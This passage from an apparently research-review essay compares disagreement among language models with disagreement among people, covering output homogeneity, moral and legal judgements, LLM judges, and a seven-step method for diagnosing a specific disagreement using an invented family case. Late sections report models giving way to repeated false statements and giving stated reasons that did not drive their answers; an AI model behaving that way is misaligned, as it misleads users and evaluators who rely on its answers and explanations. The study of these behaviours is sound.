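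The size of the gap depends on how the study cut the sets to length. A model's set contains its top choices, but readers don't rank their highlights, so a reader's set is a random draw from everything they highlighted, which lowers the agreement between readers. Nakayashiki and Watanabe therefore also took a longer list from each model and drew from it at random. The excess agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from +0.203 to +0.122, and the gap between them and two readers about halved, from 0.163 to 0.082.

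The researchers report this correction only for those two models. If the median pair's score fell by the same proportion, it would be about +0.056, just above the readers' 95% interval of +0.029 to +0.052. The evidence that models agree more than readers is therefore much stronger for the leading models than for models in general.

The models also shared a task, whereas the readers had none. When a model had to predict what readers would highlight instead of ranking sentences by importance, its agreement with its original choices fell to 39% of its normal agreement with itself. When the original task was reworded, the figure was 91%. The model may have agreed less partly because it did the new task less well, but sharing a goal probably explains some of the agreement between models. A study comparing people with and without instructions could show how much.

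### Open-ended answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 requests from real chatbot conversations that allow almost any answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. Each model answered each request 50 times. The average similarity between two models' answers, measured with embeddings, ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

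The study had no human answers to compare these with. Its only reference point was the similarity between randomly paired answers, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than answers to unrelated requests. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they found that even pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

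Between 20 and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. In one of the original tests, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, so a smaller effect remains. But that test compared answers from the same model, and the effect between different models may be even smaller.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to, which avoids the problems of embeddings. A river appeared in 90.2% of the original models' answers and in 80.5% of answers from 15 other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. People have also compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and neither study measured how often people would make that comparison today.

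*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compares people with models on simpler tasks. It gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. The main comparison uses seven models from different developers. The table shows the average embedding distance between two sets of answers, so a higher number means more variety.

| Test | Two models | Two people |
|---|---|---|
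| List creative uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were about as original as people's when judged one at a time, so someone who used a single model would have no reason to suspect that other users were getting similar ideas. Differences in format explain part of the gap on the first test, since the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses. A system prompt that demanded bold answers and promised $200 for the best score raised the models' distance from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

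The people in this study were paid and all had the same instructions. If shared instructions make people more alike, the gap would have been larger without them. The models date from 2024, so the exact distances may not hold for newer ones.

### Moral and legal judgement

Variety in judgements about how people should behave may matter more than variety in metaphors. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities that a court might have to judge, such as how many days someone can take to accept a contract with no deadline. About half of the people gave a reasonable amount, as the models did, and the rest gave an ideal one. The models' answers were often within the human range but varied less than people's, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour governments and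 companies. Patel and colleagues consider these differences suggestive and call for more research.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had posted 51,776 judgements, about 32 per dilemma. Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points for the best GPT models and 28 for Claude models. A panel that mixed all the models came closest, at 22 points.

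The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the gap between the models and people grew to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel. On these dilemmas, even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 groups. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine values were in both top tens. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models therefore appealed to the same popular values as people but seldom to the less common ones, such as inclusivity or child welfare.

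This comparison has some weaknesses. People judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten so that models wouldn't recognise the forum. The rewriting may have removed details that divided people. Forum members may also differ from the general public. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, are now old.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a broader sample of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests. The replies ranged from traditional to secular values and from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. If someone is struggling with a loss, for example, one reply might appeal to their faith and another might give secular advice.

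People's preferences varied widely in every country, but all 21 models' English replies leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and their scores covered only 41% of the range of people's scores. The models could write other kinds of reply. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four separate replies from a model, at least one was traditional in 15% of cases on average, and this rose to 60% when they asked for four replies that represented diverse values.

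Models may also underestimate how much cultures disagree. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, compared models' estimates of moral attitudes in different countries with the World Values Survey, which covers issues such as divorce and tax cheating. On a scale from −1 to +1, the variance was 0.075 in the survey but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models' estimates. This is weak evidence about current models, because the largest model tested had 774 million parameters and some were versions of GPT-2, from 2019. The researchers also coded missing survey answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which makes countries where many people didn't answer look stricter than they are and may explain some of the survey's variance.

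### Agreement with experts

For some tasks, the natural comparison is with experts. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The models read two replies to the same hateful message and decided which was better, or called it a tie, on each of four qualities, including coherence and aggressiveness.

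OLMo 2 32B agreed with the experts more than any other model did on these comparisons, but its average kappa was 0.107 with them and 0.390 with the other models. On coherence, its kappa was 0.214 with the experts and 0.764 with Llama 3.3 70B. On whether a reply was usable without editing, its kappa was close to zero with the experts and 0.746 with Qwen 2.5 72B.

As in the highlighting study, part of the gap comes from the procedure. The experts had scored each reply separately, and Alali and colleagues turned those scores into comparisons, about half of which were ties. When they also derived Qwen 2.5 72B's comparisons from separate scores, its kappa with the experts on coherence rose from 0.245 to 0.353. On the separate scores, OLMo's average kappa was 0.118 with other models and 0.056 with the experts. That gap is much smaller, partly because several models gave every reply the same score.

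A low kappa between a model and experts is also hard to interpret without knowing the kappa between the experts themselves. If two experts often disagree about whether a reply is usable, a model can't agree closely with both of them.

### When models disagree too little

Models disagree surprisingly little on many open questions. A low disagreement rate does not prove that the shared answer is correct, because models can make the same errors. They may also share a default answer to a question on which people disagree for good reasons.

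Answers from several models are not a sample of human opinion. Suppose a city council asks ten models whether to close a street to cars, and all ten say yes. Ten residents picked at random from a city split 55 to 45 in favour would all say yes only 0.25% of the time (0.55¹⁰). The council might therefore conclude that residents overwhelmingly support the closure, when the models may just share a default answer.

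Adding more models would probably not help much. In Russo and colleagues' study, mixing ten models reduced the gap with people only from 25 points to 22. Asking one model for diverse views would give the council a better range of arguments, but the council would still have to ask residents to learn how many hold each view.

### Carelessness and ignorance

A serious objection to using human disagreement as a target is that people also disagree because they are careless or badly informed, and nobody wants a model's advice to reproduce those faults. In a 1961 study that Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite, people who selected the important sentences in a text made different selections when they repeated the task later.

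Random choices may also account for some of the variety that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 requests, including about seven for each of the two dimensions. If someone chose at random between a traditional reply (0), a balanced one (0.5) and a secular one (1), the standard deviation of their average score over seven choices would be about 0.15. Some people who clicked at random would therefore appear traditional and others secular.

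Disagreement between people needs the same correction for self-disagreement as disagreement between models. Suppose two people differ on 40% of dilemmas, and each changes their own answer on 25% when asked again a month later. Subtracting 25 from 40 leaves a lasting difference of 15 points. If two models differ on 20% and each differs from itself on 10%, their lasting difference is 10 points. The correction reduces the people's disagreement from twice the models' to one and a half times.

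Carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however, because people still varied more than models after Patel and colleagues removed extreme answers, which probably included many typing errors. Some disagreement is also worth keeping. An objection to closing the street is only noise if the resident misread the map, but the council should hear from a resident who objects because they drive a disabled parent to hospital.

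How much noise a model should reproduce depends on what it is used for. A researcher predicting survey results needs to allow for careless answers, because the real survey will contain them, but someone who wants advice does not.

Researchers need answers from the same people on two occasions, preferably with different wording, to separate carelessness from lasting disagreement. The highlighting study compares readers with themselves (+0.239), but it uses two random draws from one set of highlights, not two readings. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings of each of 750 answers, which show how divided people are but not whether they would give the same ratings again, because each person rated an answer only once.

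Repeating a question would not remove disagreement caused by ignorance, because a person can hold the same false belief for years. Researchers could instead give people the relevant facts, check that they understand them, and ask again. They could also use people's written explanations to set aside answers that rest on a misreading or a false belief, do the same for the models, and compare the disagreement that remains. Russo and colleagues have explanations from forum members, and a later dataset from Zhang, Milli and colleagues contains 233,319 comparisons of replies, with explanations for 44% of the choices.

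## Working out the cause of a particular disagreement

Knowing how often models or people disagree doesn't explain why two models gave different answers to one question. Suppose someone asks four models, A to D: "My sister's husband told me in confidence that he has lost their savings. He has promised to tell her in three weeks. They sign for a house in 18 days. Should I tell her now?" A and C say yes, and B and D say no. The models, the case and all its results are invented.

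### Why the answers are not enough

A researcher might try to find the cause by asking more questions of the same kind. Suppose that A and B give these answers:

| Should the user break the confidence? | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The husband will confess in three weeks, and the sister signs in 18 days | Yes | No |
| A flatmate who spent the rent money will confess in two weeks, and the rent is due in 12 days | Yes | No |
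| A friend will announce her engagement in a week, and waiting harms nobody | No | No |

At least two explanations fit this table. One is that B has the same priorities as A but counts a week as five days, so it calculates that the husband will confess in 15 days, before the sister signs, and the flatmate in 10 days, before the rent is due. The other is that B gets the dates right but gives more weight to keeping a confidence than to protecting someone's money. More rows like the first two would not help distinguish these explanations, because B would give the same answers under either one.

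The researcher needs an answer key, a changed input or the models' reasons to tell the possible explanations apart. For an answer key, the researcher could ask B how many days are in three weeks and check the answer against 21. The changed input could give both periods in days, 21 and 18. B should then say yes if it had miscounted and no if it puts keeping confidences first. B's reasons might include the sentence "She will know before she signs," which would reveal the mistake.

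*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves more generally that even a complete record of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to determine both what the agent wants and how it plans to get it, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The test with days therefore also assumes that B understands "21 days" correctly. Every test of a cause needs such an assumption, and the researcher should state it.

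### Seven steps

The procedure starts with the cheapest checks. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Step | Noise | Error | Gap in the question or rules | Difference in values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the call | The split comes and goes | The split usually stays | The split stays, or a model alternates between permitted answers | The split stays |
| 2. Reword and reorder | Answers follow the form of the question | The split usually stays | The split may change if a wording hints at one reading | The split stays |
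| 3. Ask what each model assumed | No consistent difference | One model relies on something false | The models fill in a missing detail or define a term differently | The models assume the same facts |
| 4. Supply the fact or a calculation tool | No lasting effect | The mistaken model changes its answer | The models agree if the gap was a missing fact | The split stays |
| 5. Supply the rule or a clarification | No lasting effect | The split stays, unless the mistake was about the rule | The models agree, and reverse together if the clarification is reversed | The models may obey the rule and agree |
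| 6. Show each model the other's reasons | Changes in any direction | The mistaken model withdraws a specific claim | Each model accepts the other's reading as possible | Each model accepts the other's facts but keeps its answer |
| 7. Test the same trade-off in new cases | No pattern | The split recurs only where the mistake matters | The split recurs only where the question or rules are silent | The split recurs in the same direction wherever the values conflict |

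Repeating the question comes first because the later steps compare answers before and after a change. If B answers no in 60% of runs, a no will be followed by a yes 40% of the time even if the text added to the prompt has no effect. Comparing about 20 runs with the addition to 20 without it is safer. A third set of runs, with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, would show whether any addition has the same effect. The rewordings should include one that asks for a decision in free text, because yes-or-no answers are also influenced by the answer word and its position, as Huang found.

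The third step is to ask about assumptions directly, because answers are a poor guide to them. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) note that a model may give the same answer under two readings because it has information about only one of them, which hides a real ambiguity. It may also answer two equivalent wordings differently, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Having a model list the possible readings, without answering any of them, detected ambiguous questions slightly better than comparing answers did (an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.61). Neither score is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a person should also read the question and look for gaps.

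Two models may also disagree because they have learned different readings of the question. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has different answers for different films. A model that has learned about only one of the films can't give the other answer. The paper proposes a check in which the model answers the question, writes the clarification that would make that answer correct, and then answers the clarified question. If the two answers match, the model can probably use that reading.

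If the models assumed the same facts, the rules may be the cause of the disagreement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai law exam answer marked by three examiners and three models. All six agreed on which citation the candidate had left out, but one examiner put the answer in a low band, two put it in a high one, and all three models chose the middle. They differed because the marking regulation didn't cover such a case, so more information about the answer would not have settled the disagreement.

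The fourth step can reveal an error even when nobody knows the full answer. For example, supplying the true word counts doubled the average correlation between seven models that had to count details in company calls. If models still disagree after the fifth step, that doesn't rule out ambiguity. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found that stating the intended reading of a question helped Gemini-2.5-Flash much more than Qwen3-8B, because some models lacked the knowledge to answer even the clarified question.

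Clarifying a question can show how many of a model's failures ambiguity explains. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected none of 20 flawed mechanics problems when one assumption was implicit, and 5 of 20 when it was stated. It followed the intended assumption on the other 15 but still didn't reject them. So although the original wording was unclear, most of the failures were the model's errors.

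Models may still disagree under a clear rule if they apply it with different strictness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) examined cases where GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash disagreed about whether an answer met explicit marking criteria. The criteria were unambiguous, but GPT-4o-mini applied them more leniently. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the three judges that read OpenAI's whole spec also agreed only moderately on which replies complied with it.

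The last step provides the main positive evidence for a difference in values. Researchers should not infer such a difference just because the other steps fail to explain the disagreement. They should write down the predicted answers to the new cases before running them, and include some cases where the values don't conflict and they predict that the models will agree.

### Two outcomes for the family case

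Suppose B says no in 19 of 20 runs and D in 18, and rewording makes no difference. When the researcher asks what they assumed, both write that the sister will hear the news before she signs. With a calendar tool, B says yes in 18 of 20 runs and D in 17. The researcher then changes the husband's promise from three weeks to 15 days, and all four models say no. These results suggest that the disagreement came from an error, with B and D miscounting the days. The last test also suggests that all four models weigh the confidence against the house in much the same way, so the researcher has little reason to go on to the remaining steps.

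Suppose instead that B and D are just as consistent but correctly state that the sister would sign three days before the confession. The calendar then doesn't change any model's answer. The researcher adds the rule from the developer's spec that models should respect confidences unless doing so would cause serious harm. A and C count a house the couple can't afford as serious harm, while B and D don't. All four say yes if the researcher adds that serious harm includes large financial losses, and all four say no if the researcher adds that it means only physical danger. The disagreement therefore comes from the rule not specifying what counts as serious harm.

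But the gap doesn't explain why B and D are always on the same side of it. After reading A's reasons, B accepts that the sister could lose her deposit, but it still says no. The researcher then tries 16 new cases that the rule doesn't settle, such as a friend who is hiding a failed exam from the parents paying for the course, and predicts that B and D will keep the confidence and A and C will break it. The prediction is right in 14. In four further cases, the person has already given permission to tell, and all the models agree. These results support the explanation that the models have different values, which affect their answers when the rule doesn't settle the case. The developer can settle the savings case by clarifying "serious harm", but should expect the models to differ again over other confidences.

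### Eighty-six disagreements sorted by hand

Researchers rarely examine individual disagreements this closely, but *Doc2CI* (Ghaleb, 2026) does so for a programming task. Continuous integration (CI) services build and test software automatically whenever a programmer changes it, following instructions in a configuration file. Ghaleb took 3,363 descriptions of such files from the documentation of four services and had 16 models write a file for each. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and 14 open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, all old by late 2026.

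A program scored each file on its similarity to the example in the documentation. On 852 descriptions, at least one model scored 0.72 or more and another 0.35 or less. Ghaleb randomly sampled 86 of these, compared the best output with the two worst for each, and recorded the main cause of the gap.

| Main cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One model wrote a fragment and another a complete file | 51 | A one-line permission setting, alone or inside a full workflow |
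| An output was broken | 18 | An introductory sentence with no configuration after it |
| The reference answer was unsuitable | 15 | A file for installing a server, not a CI configuration |
| Both outputs were valid alternatives | 1 | Two valid blocks of variables with different content |
| The description allowed several answers | 1 | "Use Ubuntu 22.04", which two different settings can express |

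Only 18 of the 86 disagreements (21%) came from plainly broken outputs. Errors were much more common in the files generally. In a separate sample of 385 files, Ghaleb attributed 77% of the faults to the models and 15% to the description or reference. The largest disagreements had different causes from the typical fault, so a large gap usually did not mean a bad model.

The table probably understates how often the request was underspecified. Ghaleb prompted the models for a configuration that was both "minimal" and "valid", which could mean either the shortest relevant fragment or the shortest file that works alone. For one service, GitHub Actions, GPT-4o wrote fragments 80% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 2%, so the two models seem to have interpreted the instruction differently. Many of the 51 cases could therefore count as underspecified requests, although the descriptions were clear. Valid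 alternatives were also less likely to be selected, because two correct files for the same task would seldom differ enough in their similarity to the reference.

Sixteen of the 18 broken outputs and 14 of the 15 unsuitable references came from one service, CircleCI, and Ghaleb acknowledges that some weak outputs there could belong in either group. Counting those 14 cases as broken outputs would raise the share of disagreements caused by broken outputs from 21% to 37%. Ghaleb also recorded only one main cause for each disagreement, so the counts don't measure how often causes combined.

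The proportions don't carry over to value questions. A program can check whether a configuration file follows the service's format, but there is no comparable check for advice about a sister's savings. Differences in values also had little chance to appear in Ghaleb's task. It still helps to read the answers and check the scoring before blaming the models, because answers to moral questions can also differ in completeness. One model might say only "Tell her", while another explains how to give the husband a day to confess first and then tell her. A judge might score these as different positions, although under either piece of advice the sister would know before she signs.

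### Clarifying rules and exchanging reasons

Changing one factor and measuring the disagreement again gives better evidence of a cause than sorting cases by eye. In October 2026, Han and Kim (*Agreement Without Alignment*, 2026) tested whether unclear scoring rules caused disagreement between five judge models: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They divided each set of rules into clauses and found those the judges disagreed on most often. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses and, as a control, an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

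On a dataset of 400 news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while the control edits left it almost unchanged at 0.572. The wording of the disputed clauses had therefore caused some of the disagreement, but most of it remained after the rewriting. On a dataset of medical conversations, the rewriting didn't raise alpha, and on a dataset of other dialogues, the increase was smaller than the threshold Han and Kim had set in advance.

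The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change on the summaries either. The editor could use disagreement to find the unclear clauses, but not to work out which reading the experts had in mind. The new wording may have led all the judges to the same wrong reading. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find such clauses, and using a small set of human judgements or the original instructions to decide how to rewrite them.

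Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested what happens when models exchange reasons. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged who was at fault in 1,000 contested dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each debate, two models answered separately and, if they disagreed, read each other's verdicts and explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. The prompt instructed them to look for the correct verdict and not to change their answer just to agree.

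Claude and GPT agreed immediately on 66.1% of the dilemmas, agreed in a later round on 24.5%, and never agreed on 9.4%. They therefore resolved almost three quarters of their initial disagreements after exchanging reasons. Claude made nearly all the changes, revising its first verdict on 28.2% of the dilemmas, while GPT revised its own on only 3.1%. Because the changes were so one-sided, the later agreement does not show that most of the disagreements had been mistakes or misunderstandings.

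The order of speaking reversed this pattern. When Claude answered first and GPT read its verdict before answering, they agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time. When GPT went first, they agreed only 40% of the time, less often than when they answered separately. Which model gave way depended largely on how the researchers arranged the conversation. This suggests that the exchange did not mainly correct mistakes, because if it had, the models should have settled on the better-supported verdict in either order. Each experiment ran only once, and these models are old, so newer ones may respond to argument differently.

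The overlap between the values the two models cited also rose, by 30 to 60% in debates that ended in agreement and by 6 to 17% in debates that didn't. A change in priorities may have led to the new verdict, or a model that adopted the other's verdict may have copied its justification too.

### How the procedure can mislead

Some models give way to almost any objection. University of Arizona News' *Study* describes tests of seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations with repeated false statements or increasing argument. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. In the family case, the researcher should therefore also try telling B only that another model disagrees. If B changes its answer as often as it does after reading A's argument, the argument doesn't explain the change. Another check would be to give B a deliberately bad argument.

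Discussion can also push a whole group in one direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that six models became more willing to accept harm to a few people to increase overall welfare when they judged dilemmas as a group. A similar shift could lead all four models to tell the sister, and their agreement would not show that B and D had been wrong.

The reasons a model gives may be incomplete or invented after the fact. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two conflicting instructions of equal authority about which persona to adopt. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. When they were simply answering a task, only 7% of their answers stated that the personas were incompatible, and half mentioned no tension. A missing reason is therefore weak evidence that a model overlooked something. Asking for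 the reason later may not help, because the model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on its answer.

A better test is to change the fact the model cites as its reason. If B gives not breaking a confidence as its reason for refusing, the researcher can change the question so that the husband mentioned the loss openly at a family dinner the sister missed. B should now tell her. If it still refuses, the confidence probably did not decide its answer.

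A disagreement may also have several causes, and a successful remedy doesn't always identify them. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, studied judges that disagree with themselves. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged 500 conversations against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's spec, first with all the rules together and then with one rule at a time. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude judged that this broke the rule on regulated advice when given that rule alone, but not when given all 57.

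Verdicts on the whole set conflicted with the separate verdicts in roughly 40 to 80% of conversations, depending on the judge. Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B, reduced its conflict rate from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules without changing the judge also reduced conflicts. About a fifth of conversations became consistent, and only 4% became inconsistent. Liao and colleagues conclude that both the judge's reasoning and the rules contributed to the conflicts.

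That is plausible, but the training result is weak evidence for it. Training rewarded the judge for matching its separate verdicts, which would reduce the inconsistency whatever had caused it. Noise may also have contributed. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 2% of its separate verdicts, independently for each rule, 68% of harmless conversations would get at least one false alarm from 57 rules. But noise can't explain all of the inconsistency, because the judges were consistently more lenient on many individual rules when they saw the full set. Someone who supplies a rule at the fifth step should therefore test it both alone and with the rules around it.

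The researcher can separate two causes by testing each remedy alone and both together. Suppose B keeps the husband's confidence in 95% of runs with the original prompt, 60% with the calendar, 55% with the clarification of serious harm, and 5% with both. Then the miscounted days and the unclear rule both contributed, and a researcher who tried only one remedy would have missed the other cause.

Finally, a clarification can produce agreement by changing the question. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used software to rewrite vague rules until one model, reading them in 12 different ways, reached more uniform verdicts. In the paper's list of revisions, a rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule that they must not "promote or condone" it. (Another passage gives the wordings in the opposite order.)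 The entropy of the verdicts fell from 0.265 to 0.027. But a cake recipe arguably breaks the original rule, because it does nothing to oppose torture, and clearly complies with the new one. Most of the seven people who checked the revision, however, saw no substantial change in meaning.

In the family case, adding that the sister has asked to hear any news about her money might lead all four models to answer yes. But her request would be a new reason to tell her, one the user never mentioned. The researcher can guard against this by writing two clarifications that favor opposite answers and asking people, before any model answers, whether each one fits what the user wrote. If both fit, the original question was open, and if neither does, the models' agreement is about a different case.
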